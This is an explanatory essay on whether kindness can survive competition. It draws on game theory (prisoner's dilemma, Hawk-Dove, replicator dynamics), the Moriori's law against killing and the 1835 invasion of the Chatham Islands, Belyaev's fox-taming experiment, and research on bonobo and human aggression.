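# Can highly capable minds be kind? Cooperation, competition and selection

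## What is being asked, and the game theory it needs

Whether highly capable minds can be kind is a question in biology, economics and moral philosophy. It arises because an agent that gives up time, food or safety for another has less left, while an agent that takes the gift and returns nothing has more. If the two compete over things that help them survive, grow or win imitators, the takers should spread faster than the givers. The question is then whether kindness can last among people, societies or machines that are good at getting what they want, if ruthless agents can exploit kind ones.

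The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, stated the worry in its simplest form. Power wins competitions, and power is not the same thing as goodness, so whenever someone can trade some goodness for some power, doing so may make them more likely to win. He was describing the very long run, after machines have overtaken human labour, and he presented the worry as a rough impression that needed analysis. Much of the argument depends on how its terms are defined.

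Kindness, in what follows, is caring about another's welfare for its own sake, including when the other cannot repay or retaliate. Cooperation is acting at some cost to oneself so that another gains, from whatever motive. A disposition is a lasting tendency to act in a certain way, as distinct from a single choice. With these words fixed, three claims come apart that people often run together:

- Capable agents will cooperate when it pays.
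- A kind disposition can survive selection.
- A capable agent will be kind to those who cannot repay it.

Any of these can hold while the others fail. A merchant who never cheats a regular customer but robs every traveller he will not see again cooperates when it benefits him, and is not kind. A people might stay kind for centuries only because nobody ruthless ever reached its shores, so its survival would not show that ability makes anyone kinder. And an agent might care deeply about the helpless and lose everything to a rival because of it. The most common mistake is to take evidence that cooperation benefits those who cooperate as evidence that the strong will be kind to the weak. The benefit comes from what a partner can give or withhold, so it is absent when the partner can do neither.

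### One round of the prisoner's dilemma

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its best-known model of this problem is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The table shows the points each player earns, with the row player's points first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
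|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column player cooperates, the row player earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the column player defects, the row player earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is therefore strictly dominant, meaning that it earns more whatever the other player does. Guessing the other player's intentions doesn't change this. If the column player cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns the row player 3p on average and defecting earns 1 + 4p, so defecting earns 1 + p more for any p. The column player can reason the same way, so both defect and earn 1 when both could have earned 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that each player needs to know only their own payoffs to follow this argument.

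Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing their own choice alone. A player who leaves mutual defection drops from 1 to 0, whereas a player who leaves mutual cooperation rises from 3 to 5. The mathematician John Nash introduced the idea in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (1950). An equilibrium need not be good for anyone. The concept also assumes that each player acts independently, without collaborating or communicating with the others, as Nash made explicit in *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951). Players who can make binding agreements, or who meet repeatedly and can respond to each other's last move, are playing a different game.

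The dilemma can trap unselfish players too, because the points can stand for anything a player wants. Two charities that each care only about their own refugees can ruin each other in a bidding war for the same lorries. The dilemma disappears when the players care enough about each other's success. Suppose a player values each point that goes to the other at some fraction w of a point of her own. If the other player cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3w to her and defecting is worth 5. If the other player defects, cooperating is worth 5w and defecting is worth 1 + w. Once w exceeds two-thirds, she does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. Two such players will both cooperate and collect 3 points each.

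If she is paired with someone who cares only for himself, though, she gets 0 and he gets 5. She may think this is her best available choice. Her kindness has changed what she wants but not the points, and if points determine who has children, customers or imitators, there will be fewer like her in the next round.

### From single choices to populations

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone in a population uses it, no rare alternative can displace it. *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (Maynard Smith and Price, 1973) brought this idea into wide use. Let E(A, B) be the payoff to strategy A against strategy B. Then S is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy M, either E(S, S) > E(M, S), or E(S, S) = E(M, S) and E(S, M) > E(M, M). In the first case, M does worse against S than S does against itself. In the second, M does equally well against S, but it loses ground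 once its users start to meet each other, because S does better against M than M does against itself.

The clause about ties makes this stricter than Nash equilibrium, which lets a newcomer that does equally well drift in. Defection meets this stricter condition in the prisoner's dilemma because a defector among defectors earns 1, while a lone cooperator among them earns 0. Cooperation fails it because a lone defector among cooperators earns 5 while they earn 3.

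Stability determines where a population will stay. To describe how it moves, we can use the replicator dynamics, a model in which strategies that earn more than average become more common. In its simplest form, a strategy's share in the next generation is its present share multiplied by its payoff and divided by the average payoff. In a population of 90% cooperators, where individuals meet at random and play the one-round game, cooperators earn 2.7 on average, defectors 4.6, and the whole population 2.89. If nothing else affects reproduction, the cooperators' share falls to 84% after one generation, then 75%, 63%, 48% and 31%. By the eighth generation it is below 1%, and the average payoff has fallen to almost exactly 1. Defectors earn more than cooperators at every step, even though payoffs fall for both groups at nearly every step.

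This result depends partly on the assumption that some defectors are present at the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) notes that the replicator dynamics cannot introduce a strategy that nobody uses, so a population of only cooperators stays that way. But if even a few defectors arrive, they will spread. The population's safety also depends on agents only inheriting or imitating strategies. The same entry describes a different rule, under which agents know every possible strategy and its payoff, and can adopt one they have never seen used. Such agents could discover exploitation by themselves, so in this case greater ability removes a protection that cooperation had among simpler creatures.

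The other assumption is that players meet at random. The entry also describes models by Martin Nowak and Robert May in which players sit on a square grid and play only with their neighbours. Defection still strictly dominates in any single encounter, but the outcome depends on the exact payoffs. When defecting against a cooperator earned 2.8 and mutual cooperation earned 1.1, defectors filled the grid within six generations. When defecting against a cooperator earned only 1.2, cooperators and defectors coexisted. At an intermediate reward of 1.61, with slightly lower payoffs elsewhere, neither group ever gained lasting control. Cooperators on a grid can form clumps, where they mostly meet one another.

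### Hawks and doves

The prisoner's dilemma makes things look bleaker than they need be, because in it defection is the better reply even to a defector. Violence is often different. If the other side is sure to fight, it may be best to walk away. The Hawk-Dove game captures this. Two individuals contest a prize of value V. A hawk attacks and keeps on until it wins or suffers an injury; a dove retreats as soon as the other attacks. Two doves share the prize. Two hawks fight, and each has an even chance of winning V or of bearing the cost of injury, C, so each can expect (V − C)/2. With V = 4 and C = 10 the payoffs are these:

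| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| A hawk earns | −3 | 4 |
| A dove earns | 0 | 2 |

In a population of only doves, each earns 2, the highest average possible in this game. But a single hawk among them earns 4, so hawks will multiply. In a population of only hawks, each earns −3, and a single dove does better, earning 0, because it keeps out of fights. If h is the share of hawks, a hawk's expected payoff is 4 − 7h and a dove's is 2 − 2h. These are equal when h is 0.4. Above that share doves do better and below it hawks do, so the population returns to 40% hawks. In general, the stable share is V/C.

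At equilibrium everyone earns an average of 1.2 points, 0.8 less than if no one fought, because 16% of meetings are between two hawks, who each lose an average of 5 points to injury. So peace can be better for everyone and still be unstable. The risk of injury also keeps aggression from taking over. If the harm from injury, C, rises from 10 to 40, hawks shrink to 10% of the population. If C falls below V, attacking becomes the better choice against everyone, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

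The 40% figure fits two different populations. In one, four individuals in ten always fight and the rest never do, while in the other, every individual fights on four occasions in ten. Only the first contains anyone with a peaceful disposition, so we cannot work out how many individuals are peaceful by counting peaceful acts. The population can also get its 2 points back if contestants can tell who was there first, and fight when they are in possession but retreat when they are intruding. Nobody then fights, though this peace depends on the owners' readiness to do so. Each individual earns 4 half the time and 0 the other half, and neither hawks nor doves can invade.

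Maynard Smith and Price got a similar result in the original study. They simulated five strategies, with 2,000 contests for each possible pairing; the two-strategy game is a later simplification. They wanted to know why animals of the same species so rarely use their worst weapons on each other. Male snakes, for instance, wrestle without biting, and a mule deer holds back when its opponent turns and exposes its flank. The usual explanation had been that restraint is good for the species, but they asked whether it might be good for the individual.

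"The Logic of Animal Conflict" simulated fights between animals and found that restraint could benefit the individual under the conditions it set. A winner gained 60 points, a seriously injured animal lost 100, and each dangerous blow had a one-in-ten chance of causing such an injury. Against hawks, which always struck dangerous blows, a hawk averaged −19.5, while a "Mouse", which never struck one and fled from any, averaged 19.5. Against Mice, a hawk averaged 80 and a Mouse 29. The strategy that the others could not displace was "Retaliator", which fought by the conventions until its opponent broke them and then struck back. Hawks averaged −18.1 against Retaliators.

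Among Retaliators, Mice scored 29 points each, the same as the Retaliators themselves. Maynard Smith and Price still called Retaliator stable, but it doesn't meet the strict definition above, because a tie allows Mice to drift into the population. Retaliators protect the Mice by hitting back at attackers, but this seems to keep them safe only while they are few. Once Mice exceed about 7% of the population, Retaliators begin to do worse than a type that occasionally tests opponents with a dangerous blow and keeps attacking if they don't hit back.

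The result has limits that matter for powerful agents. Maynard Smith and Price considered what would happen if a single blow had a nine in ten chance of causing serious injury. Whoever struck first then had the advantage, and Hawk became stable. The same happened if losing a contest was as bad as being seriously injured in it, as it would be for an animal with only one chance to mate. Restraint is advantageous when a victim can survive the first blow and retaliate, and when the loser of a contest still has something to gain from staying alive and uninjured. Even then, the model explains restraint without showing any concern for the rival, since a deer may spare its rival's flank only because doing so benefits itself.

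### What selection acts on

None of this arithmetic involves genes. Suppose each person occasionally compares results with someone chosen at random and, if the other person earned more, copies their way of acting with a probability proportional to the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a proof that this kind of imitation also produces the replicator dynamics. A custom can therefore spread or die out according to the same equation as an inherited trait, without anyone dying or having children. Carlsmith counts war, rivalry between firms and competition for imitators as forms of competition alongside biological evolution.

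The same equation may describe genes, customs, firms and software, but they spread at different speeds. A gene spreads only when its carriers breed. Adults can pass on a custom within a lifetime, a firm can expand or go bankrupt in less time, and people can copy a piece of software as soon as they prefer it. The payoff also differs. It is surviving offspring for genes, imitators for customs, revenue for firms and installed copies for software. A trait that does well by one measure may do badly by another. For example, celibacy leaves no descendants, but monastic orders have recruited new members for centuries.

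The unit of selection, meaning the thing that multiplies or disappears, matters just as much. When firms compete, a company whose staff treat one another generously may outgrow one whose staff undermine one another. Generosity then spreads even if generous people do less well than selfish ones inside each firm. The same company may still be merciless to its suppliers. With software, the people who choose which version to copy decide what is rewarded, and they may prefer a program that defers to its users over one that gains an advantage over them.

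## The Moriori, who outlawed killing and were invaded

Selection can also act on whole peoples, through conquest. In *The Parable of the Tribes* (1984), the American writer Andrew Schmookler imagines several tribes within reach of one another. All can have peace if all choose it, but suppose one is ambitious and strong. It may destroy one neighbour and take its land, then conquer another and put its people to work. A third may escape to a remote place nobody else wants. The rest may defend themselves, but if the aggressor's strength comes from better weapons or tighter organisation, they will have to adopt something similar. Destruction, absorption, withdrawal and imitation all spread the ways of power. A single tribe can therefore take the choice of peace away from all the others, and some writers have the same worry about alien civilisations.

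Schmookler argued that competition between societies had favoured the customs that made them powerful. He wanted to explain why ten thousand years of invention had not done more for human happiness, since history should show fairly steady improvement if people simply kept the customs that served them best. Such customs can spread without anyone loving power. Similarly, when soot blackened Britain, a species of moth grew darker because predators caught the pale ones, though darkness played no part in how the moths flew or fed. Schmookler thought the process was slow, so weak societies might survive beside strong ones for centuries.

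The argument applies only if the tribes are in contact, the aggressor is stronger than its victims, and no government above them protects the weak. Societies must also have a reason to expand. Schmookler's is population growth, because a society that stops at its neighbour's border has to let deaths catch up with births. Peaceful people can survive by fleeing, which is one of his four outcomes, but once they have nowhere left to go, only the other three remain.

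His list leaves out some possibilities, such as peaceful tribes joining forces or making themselves so dangerous to attack that the strong tribe leaves them alone. Schmookler would probably count both as imitation, since both require power. But this makes the theory hard to refute, because the ways of power spread whether a tribe loses or defends itself successfully. It may be more useful to ask how much a people has to change to be safe. A tribe that trains some archers and otherwise lives as before gives up much less than one that turns itself into an army.

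### Nunuku's law

The Moriori are the Polynesian people of the Chatham Islands, 767 km south-east of mainland New Zealand. They call the largest island Rēkohu. The New Zealand Government's *Deed of Settlement of Historical Claims* (2020) contains two histories of them, one that Moriori wrote and one that they agreed with the Crown. For the early centuries, both rely heavily on traditions that elders recited in the 1800s.

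According to these traditions, war and cannibalism broke out after a later group of canoes reached the islands. Nunuku-whenua, a spiritual leader with relatives on both sides, came between the warring tribes and told them to stop. He still allowed fights with wooden staffs as thick as his two thumbs, but these had to end as soon as anyone drew blood. He said the islands had enough for everyone, and he cursed anyone who disobeyed to have their bowels rot.

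The deed also describes how Moriori passed the law on. They laid their weapons on a sacred altar. When a boy came of age, his father took down an old weapon, handed it to him and explained that people had once used it to kill. The boy then put it back, promising never to take a human life. Moriori ostracised anyone they knew had broken the law. On a small island this must have been a severe punishment, since an offender had nowhere else to live.

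Other customs reduced the pressure to fight. Denise Davis and Māui Solomon (2005) report in *Moriori*, an entry in New Zealand's official online encyclopedia, that Moriori chose chiefs for skills such as fishing or catching birds, and limited births by castrating some male infants. They killed only old male seals and took the carcasses away so that the herd would return. Schmookler's growing society has to expand or let its people die, but Moriori seem to have avoided both.

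Isolation protected these arrangements. Contact with New Zealand had ended by about 600 years ago, according to the deed, and the islands had no trees large enough for new ocean-going canoes. Everyone within reach was subject to the same law and feared the same curse. Isolation kept aggressors out, but it also meant the Moriori could not escape if any came.

The sources disagree about how long the peace lasted. The deed gives about 500 years. Davis and Solomon give 600, but they also cite research that dates the settlement of the islands to about 1500, which would leave fewer than 300 years before Europeans arrived. It is also unclear how strictly people kept the law. The history agreed with the Crown concludes that they "largely honoured" it, so there may have been some killings. Even the shortest of these periods spans many generations, which shows that a society can ban killing without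 soon collapsing.

### The invasion of 1835

Outsiders first tested the law in 1791, when the crew of HMS *Chatham*, a British ship blown off course by a storm, shot a Moriori man named Tamakaroro during a misunderstanding over his fishing nets. Davis and Solomon write that the elders held Moriori partly responsible and devised a ritual for greeting later visitors. Sealers and whalers followed, bringing new diseases and wiping out the seal colonies that had given Moriori food and clothing. Some of their ships had Māori sailors, who took news of the islands back to New Zealand.

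In late 1835 about 900 people from two Māori tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, sailed to Rēkohu on a British ship. They had heard that the islands were attractive and believed that Moriori would offer little resistance, according to the New Zealand Parliament's *Moriori Claims Settlement Act 2021* (2021). The ship made two voyages, bringing about 470 people on 17 November and about 430 on 5 December, according to Te Ara's *Chatham Islands*. The ship was short of food and water, and most of the first party were sick when they landed. Moriori fed them and nursed them back to health.

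The newcomers then began walking across the land to claim it, as was their custom, and killed the few Moriori who resisted. In early 1836 about a thousand Moriori met at Te Awapātiki, on the east coast, and debated for three days. The younger men wanted to fight and, according to Davis and Solomon, argued that Moriori were a strong people and outnumbered the invaders two to one. Two elders, Torea and Tapata, replied that Nunuku's law was a covenant with the gods, and the meeting decided to offer peace and a share of the land.

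The invaders attacked as soon as the Moriori returned to their villages. In accounts from the 1870s, Māori put the dead at about 300, or one-sixth of the population. The invaders enslaved the survivors and forbade them to marry or have children. A naturalist who visited in 1841 described their ulcerated backs and wasted limbs. For a time the invaders also killed Moriori at whim, according to Verdon's *New Zealand Herald* report on the findings of the Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates breaches of the Crown's 1840 treaty with Māori. Many died of what Moriori called *kongenge*, or despair. According to Te Ara, Moriori later took pride in not having killed a single Māori.

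Ngāti Mutunga o Wharekauri, the descendants of one of the invading tribes, questioned the historical account in the New Zealand Parliament's *Moriori Claims Settlement Bill*. The committee considering the bill judged the account an accurate summary of what Moriori and the Crown had agreed, which does not mean that everyone accepts it. But in its *Submission Proposed Vesting of Taia Historic Reserve* (2020), the Ngāti Mutunga o Wharekauri Iwi Trust relied on its ancestors' conquest of the islands in 1835–36 to claim sole customary authority over a disputed reserve.

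The best evidence of kindness in this history is that Moriori nursed sick strangers who could neither hurt nor reward them. But hospitality was also a custom, and it is hard to tell from the record how much they acted out of concern for the strangers. At the council, the elders appealed to the covenant, and people can refuse to kill because their gods forbid it without caring much about those they spare. Still, Moriori kept their law when it no longer made them any safer, so they cannot have kept it only because they expected to benefit from cooperation.

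### The Moriori did not die out

The early figures below are estimates and counts of the Moriori population. The 1991 and 2013 figures count people who named Moriori as their tribe, or one of their tribes, in the New Zealand census.

| Year | Moriori | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1835 | about 1,800 | Implied by the New Zealand Parliament's figures |
| 1848 | fewer than 300 | New Zealand Government |
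| 1861 | 160 | New Zealand Government |
| 1862 | 101 | Davis and Solomon |
| 1901 | 31 on Rēkohu | New Zealand Parliament |
| 1991 | 105 | Davis and Solomon |
| 2013 | 738 | Davis and Solomon |

The elders recorded 1,561 deaths between 1835 and 1863. If about 300 people died in the first attacks, four-fifths of the deaths came later, from slavery, despair, further killings and European diseases. Submission didn't save most of those who survived the first months.

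When Tommy Solomon died in 1933, many people believed he was the last Moriori. Ethnographers had already described the Moriori as extinct and as a separate, inferior race. The New Zealand Parliament now acknowledges that the government helped spread this myth through the *School Journal*, whose 1916 and 1946 editions taught children that Māori had driven the Moriori out of New Zealand. Many descendants hid their ancestry or never learned of it, so the later rise in numbers partly reflects people reclaiming it. Moriori had about 1,700 registered members by 2021, according to *Moriori Claims Settlement Bill Passes Third Reading*, a government statement published by Scoop.

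Britain could have protected the Moriori much sooner. It annexed the islands in 1842 but sent no official until 1855, and slavery continued into the early 1860s. In 1870 the Native Land Court awarded more than 97% of the land to Māori because it gave particular weight to conquests before 1840. By then most of the conquerors had gone back to Taranaki, on the mainland, and just under 100 Moriori and about 20 Māori were living on the islands. The Waitangi Tribunal later concluded that the Crown should have secured at least half the land for Moriori.

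Māori Anglican teachers arrived in 1841, and according to the deed, Christianity apparently helped to end cannibalism and widespread killing soon afterwards. This does not fit the parable so well, because the victors gave up some of their violence without being defeated, though slavery continued. People can adopt gentler customs because they find them persuasive, even after winning by harsher ones.

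### Was the law the cause of the defeat?

The Moriori met all of Schmookler's conditions. A stronger people had reached them, nobody protected them, and they couldn't leave. But this does not show that Nunuku's law caused their defeat.

The law seems to explain why they made no common defence. Many of the men at the council wanted one, but the elders' appeal to the covenant prevailed. The law may also have helped attract the invaders, who expected little resistance. Attacking a people known never to fight back doesn't carry the risk of injury that restrains hawks in the Hawk-Dove game. But the invaders might have expected an easy conquest simply because they had muskets and Moriori did not.

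Resistance might not have worked. Moriori outnumbered the newcomers two to one, but that ratio counted everyone, including children. They had no experience of war and lived in scattered villages, and by the time of the council their enemies had recovered from the voyage. Their best chance had probably come in November, when they outnumbered the newcomers nearly four to one and most of the newcomers were ill. But they didn't yet know what the newcomers intended, so they might have missed that chance even without a law against killing.

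Events on the mainland also suggest that weapons mattered a great deal. Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama had left Taranaki after wars with better-armed tribes to the north, although they were willing to fight. In Schmookler's terms, they withdrew from one aggressor and then became the aggressor towards a weaker group.

At most, the evidence supports the claim that the law against killing made conquest easier for the invaders. Nobody can say that Moriori would have won without it. Moriori reject the description "conquered people" because, in their view, they kept both their covenant and their claim to the land.

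### Neighbours that do not fight each other

The Moriori's defeat is one case, and it cannot show that peaceful societies always lose. Douglas Fry, Geneviève Souillac and colleagues studied clusters of neighbouring societies that do not make war on each other (*Societies within peace systems avoid war and build positive intergroup relationships*, 2021). Their examples include the tribes of the Upper Xingu basin in Brazil, the Iroquois Confederacy and the European Union. These neighbours are in regular contact, so isolation cannot explain the peace between them.

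The researchers compared 16 such peace systems with 30 other societies, scoring each for features they expected to help. The peace systems tended to have a stronger shared identity, closer ties and greater dependence on one another, as well as values, rituals and leaders that favoured peace. In a machine-learning analysis, norms, values and rituals opposed to war appeared to be among the features that best distinguished the two groups.

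This is good evidence that lasting peace between neighbours is possible, but weaker evidence about what causes it. The sample is small, and a long peace may produce norms against war as well as result from them. Peace systems that outsiders destroyed long ago may also have left no record to study. Peace within a system doesn't imply peace with everyone else. The Iroquois fought outsiders fiercely, and most members of the European Union keep armies. Schmookler accepted that tribes could live in peace if all of them chose it. These cases show how tribes might do that, but not what happens when a strong outsider refuses.

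In *Warlike and Peaceful Societies*, Agner Fog (2017) proposes an explanation for why some peoples become more warlike than others. He argues that people who believe their whole group is in danger come to prefer strong leaders, strict discipline and conformity, while people who feel safe prefer equality and tolerance. In war, he reasons, each fighter risks his life but everyone in the group benefits from victory, so each has a reason to let others do the fighting. A leader who can reward the brave and punish deserters overcomes this problem. People might therefore have evolved to accept such a leader when war threatens and to resist one when it doesn't.

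Fog tested the theory against historical cases and statistical comparisons between cultures, and found that danger to the group and strict hierarchy tended to go together. These patterns support the theory but don't show which causes which. A society with ambitious warlords makes enemies who put it in danger, and leaders can exaggerate a threat to gain obedience. Comparisons between cultures are even weaker evidence that the response evolved genetically.

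Before 1791 the Moriori fit Fog's theory well, with no outside enemies and little difference in rank. They fit it less well in 1836, when the whole group faced an obvious danger and the council kept the law even though the younger men wanted to fight. Fog could answer that customs take longer than three days of debate to change. If so, a society that has adapted to safety may be slow to respond to real danger.

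### Giving up attack and giving up defence

Nunuku's law combined two separate commitments: never to attack, and never to kill, even in defence. The difference hardly mattered among Moriori, because nobody needed to defend themselves if nobody attacked. It became decisive when people arrived who had made neither commitment. A people that refused to attack but was willing to kill in defence would resemble the Retaliator in Maynard Smith and Price's simulations, which fights by the conventions until its opponent breaks them.

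Defence has drawbacks too. A society can turn its weapons and trained fighters on neighbours or its own members, and neighbours may not believe that it has them only for defence. Readiness to fight also deters attackers only if they can see it before they attack. If the younger men had won the argument in 1836, it would have been too late to discourage the invaders from sailing.

A people can also give up defending themselves by letting someone else do it. Schmookler thought that only government could restrain power for the sake of other values, though he warned that governments often embody the rule of the strong. The Moriori have lived under both kinds of government. Today they can keep Nunuku's law without an army of their own because they live in a state that has one. In 2005 they repeated the ceremony of the weapons with their children at the opening of Kopinga, their new meeting place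 on Rēkohu.

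## Foxes, bonobos and people: selection against aggression

Moriori had to teach Nunuku's law to every new generation, but an inherited temperament needs less teaching. If animals differ in how readily they attack, and the difference is partly genetic, then breeding the calmest should produce calmer descendants. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began to test this in Novosibirsk, Siberia, on silver foxes, a dark variety of the red fox.

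Belyaev wanted to explain a pattern that Darwin had noticed. Many domesticated mammals have floppy ears, curled tails, white patches or longer breeding seasons than their wild relatives, a set of traits biologists call the domestication syndrome. People had domesticated horses for transport, cattle for food and dogs for protection, so it was odd that these animals had changed in similar ways. According to *The silver fox domestication experiment* (Dugatkin, 2018), Belyaev guessed that people always needed an animal that wouldn't bite them, and that selection for tameness somehow brought the other traits along.

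### How the foxes became tame

The experiment started with 30 males and 100 vixens, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. *Early Canid Domestication* (1999), by Belyaev's colleague Lyudmila Trut, describes how the team chose which of the foxes' descendants would breed. When a pup was a month old, an experimenter offered it food by hand while trying to stroke it, and repeated the test every month until the pup was six or seven months old. The team then assigned each fox to a class. Foxes in the lowest class fled or bit, those in the next put up with handling, and those in the class above wagged their tails and whined at people. In the sixth generation the team had to add an "elite" class for foxes that sought people out, whimpered for attention and licked them as dogs do.

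The staff didn't train the foxes and kept contact with them brief, so that any change between generations would come from breeding. They selected strictly and only for tameness. By the 1990s, only 4 or 5% of males and about 20% of females typically bred. Elite foxes made up 2% of the tame population in the sixth generation, according to Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*. Trut gives 18% for the tenth generation, 35% for the twentieth, and 70 to 80% after 30 to 35 generations.

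Animal breeders predict changes like this with the breeder's equation, R = h² × S. The selection differential, S, is the difference between the average of the chosen parents and that of their whole generation. Heritability, h², is the share of the variation that parents reliably pass on through their genes. The response, R, is how far the average moves in the next generation.

Suppose foxes' tameness scores follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The tamest 5% of males then average about 70.6 and the tamest 20% of females about 64, so the parents average 67.3, which is 17.3 points above the population average. Trut's team swapped newborn pups between mothers and transplanted embryos to separate the effects of genes and upbringing. They concluded that genes accounted for about 35% of the variation in how foxes defended themselves against an experimenter. If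 we take that as the heritability, the offspring gain 0.35 × 17.3, or about 6 points, and average 56. They lose most of their parents' advantage because most of it came from upbringing and luck.

The real foxes seem to have changed more slowly than the example predicts. If friendliness follows a bell curve of constant width, and elite foxes are those above a fixed point on it, then a rise from 2% to 18% in four generations means the average moved by about 0.3 standard deviations per generation, not the predicted 0.6. To avoid inbreeding, the team also mated their foxes with others from commercial farms, which would have held the average back, and the 35% may include genetic effects that parents do not reliably pass on.

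The tame foxes' hormones changed as well as their behaviour. After 12 generations, their resting levels of corticosteroids, which are stress hormones, were just over half those of a control group, and after about 30 generations they had halved again. Tame pups first showed fear at nine weeks or later, compared with six weeks in other farm foxes, so they had longer to get used to people. The team had bred out reactive aggression, which is impulsive violence in response to threat or provocation, along with much of the fear behind it.

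But the foxes were friendly to people, which is all the team had selected for. Trut reports that pups in groups snarled fiercely at one another as they competed for a handler's attention. Their friendliness also depended on protection. Several tame foxes escaped from the farm and all came back, and Trut thought they would probably have died in the wild.

### What the founding foxes already had

Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, traced Belyaev's founding foxes to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada, which had bred foxes since the 1880s. Popular accounts often say he began with wild foxes, and Dugatkin writes that the founders amounted to a wild population. The farmers selected mainly for coats, but experts of the time thought docile foxes bred better. In 1928 a promoter named Leo Frank supplied 65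 pairs to start a fur industry in Russia. A photograph from 1922 shows him holding one of his foxes in his arms.

Belyaev's selection therefore worked on tameness that some foxes already had. This helps explain how he got results within ten generations. *Fear and Foxes*, a 2020 teaching guide, notes that starting with partly tame foxes also makes the speed of the change hard to measure. Trut had always been open about the founders' origin, writing that decades of farming had already made them tamer than wild foxes.

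The history casts more doubt on the claim about bodies. Lord and colleagues compared how often the supposed side effects occurred in the tame foxes and unselected farm foxes.

| Trait | Tame foxes | Unselected foxes | Already present on Canadian farms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12% | 1% | Yes |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% | Unknown |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% | Yes |
| Ears slow to stand up | 0.23% | 0.17% | Yes |

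White patches were much more common among the tame foxes, but Canadian farmers had deliberately bred for them. Both populations also descended from few animals, so chance alone could have made a trait common in one and rare in the other. To show that tameness brings white patches, researchers would need to find that the tamest individuals within a population are the most likely to have them. Lord and colleagues found no published data showing such a link for any of the traits.

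Other work points to captivity itself as a cause of these changes. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* (2023) notes that some traits of the syndrome also appeared in a separate line of foxes that the Russian team had bred for aggression. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* (2021) found bigger skull differences between wild and farmed foxes than between tame farm foxes and unselected ones.

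Defenders of the syndrome have narrowed their claim. In *Defining the domestication syndrome*, Wright and colleagues (2020) argued that Lord's group had set its criteria too strictly and that a small core of shared traits was real. But they agreed there was little evidence that the same genes produced both tameness and the bodily changes. Lord, Larson and Karlsson replied in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome* that tameness is the one trait all domesticated animals share, because people do not call an animal domesticated without it.

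The leading proposal for a common cause involves the neural crest, a group of cells that travel through the embryo and form pigment cells, parts of the skull and parts of the adrenal glands, which release stress hormones. If tamer animals had fewer of these cells, or slower ones, they might also have paler coats and shorter faces. *WBSCR Locus*, a 2025 review, treats the neural crest as closely tied to all the traits of the syndrome. Another 2025 review, *Hominin Population Structure, Mating Systems, and Intrasexual Competition*, reports critics' findings that the traits vary widely between species, that many seem unrelated to these cells, and that little direct evidence links the cells to behaviour. *Selection for Tameness in Red Junglefowl Recapitulates Genetic Loci* (2025), a study of the chicken's wild ancestor, links tameness to regions of the genome associated with brain changes under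 domestication, a narrower link than one between tameness and ears or coats.

The foxes remain good evidence that selection can make a population much less aggressive in a few decades. The dispute about the foxes' bodies matters because researchers have to infer the temperament of extinct humans largely from their bones.

### Bonobos and their female coalitions

Bonobos have a reputation as the peaceful relatives of chimpanzees. In 2012 Brian Hare, Victoria Wobber and Richard Wrangham proposed that bonobos had undergone self-domestication, which is selection against reactive aggression without breeding by another species. Bonobos live south of the Congo River, where no gorillas compete with them for plants on the ground. If food was easier to find there, females could have spent more time together and joined forces against males who harassed them. Males would then have fathered fewer offspring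 by bullying.

Bonobo society fits parts of this story. In *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression*, Wrangham (2019) notes that male chimpanzees reach the top rank by beating other males in fights, while male bonobos usually reach it through their mothers' support. In 2025, Martin Surbeck and colleagues used decades of records from six wild bonobo communities to show that females won about three-fifths of their conflicts with males. Most female coalitions targeted males, and females had more power where they formed coalitions more often.

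Bonobos also have slightly smaller brains than chimpanzees, and pale lips and tail tufts, which supporters of the theory count as signs of domestication. Shilton, Breski and colleagues (2020), in *Human Social Evolution*, doubt that this mixture of traits has to be called domestication. They suggest that selection for cooperation and emotional control, which they see in many other social mammals, might explain it just as well.

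It is unclear whether male bonobos are less aggressive than male chimpanzees. In 2024 Maud Mouginot and colleagues published counts of aggressive acts, made by following individual males all day. The counts covered 12 bonobos at Kokolopori in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and 14 chimpanzees at Gombe in Tanzania. The male bonobos committed nearly three times as many aggressive acts against other males as the chimpanzees did, and the figure was similar for physical attacks alone. In both species the more aggressive males mated more often, which doesn't fit well with the idea that selection works against male aggression in bonobos, at least today.

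The aggression differed in kind, though. Male chimpanzees attacked females more than male bonobos did, and they attacked in groups far more often. Chimpanzees sometimes kill each other, while there is hardly any evidence that bonobos do. Male chimpanzees may start fewer fights because a fight can bring in the opponent's allies and end in serious injury, much as hawks become rarer in the Hawk-Dove game when injuries are more harmful. A male bonobo who starts a fight with one other male risks less. So attacks can be more frequent but less dangerous, and only the lower danger supports the bonobos' reputation for peacefulness.

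The sample was small and came from one site for each species. Still, the finding is hard to reconcile with a simple version of self-domestication in which female coalitions bred calmer males. The coalitions might restrain how males behave towards females without having changed male temperament much, because a male may leave females alone only to avoid being chased off by a group of them.

### Calm people who plan killings

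Wrangham has applied the idea to humans and refined it by separating reactive aggression from proactive aggression, which is planned violence in pursuit of a goal. Punching someone over an insult is reactive, while poisoning a rival for his money is proactive and may be done calmly. According to Wrangham, the two depend on different brain processes, so an animal can have a lot of one and little of the other.

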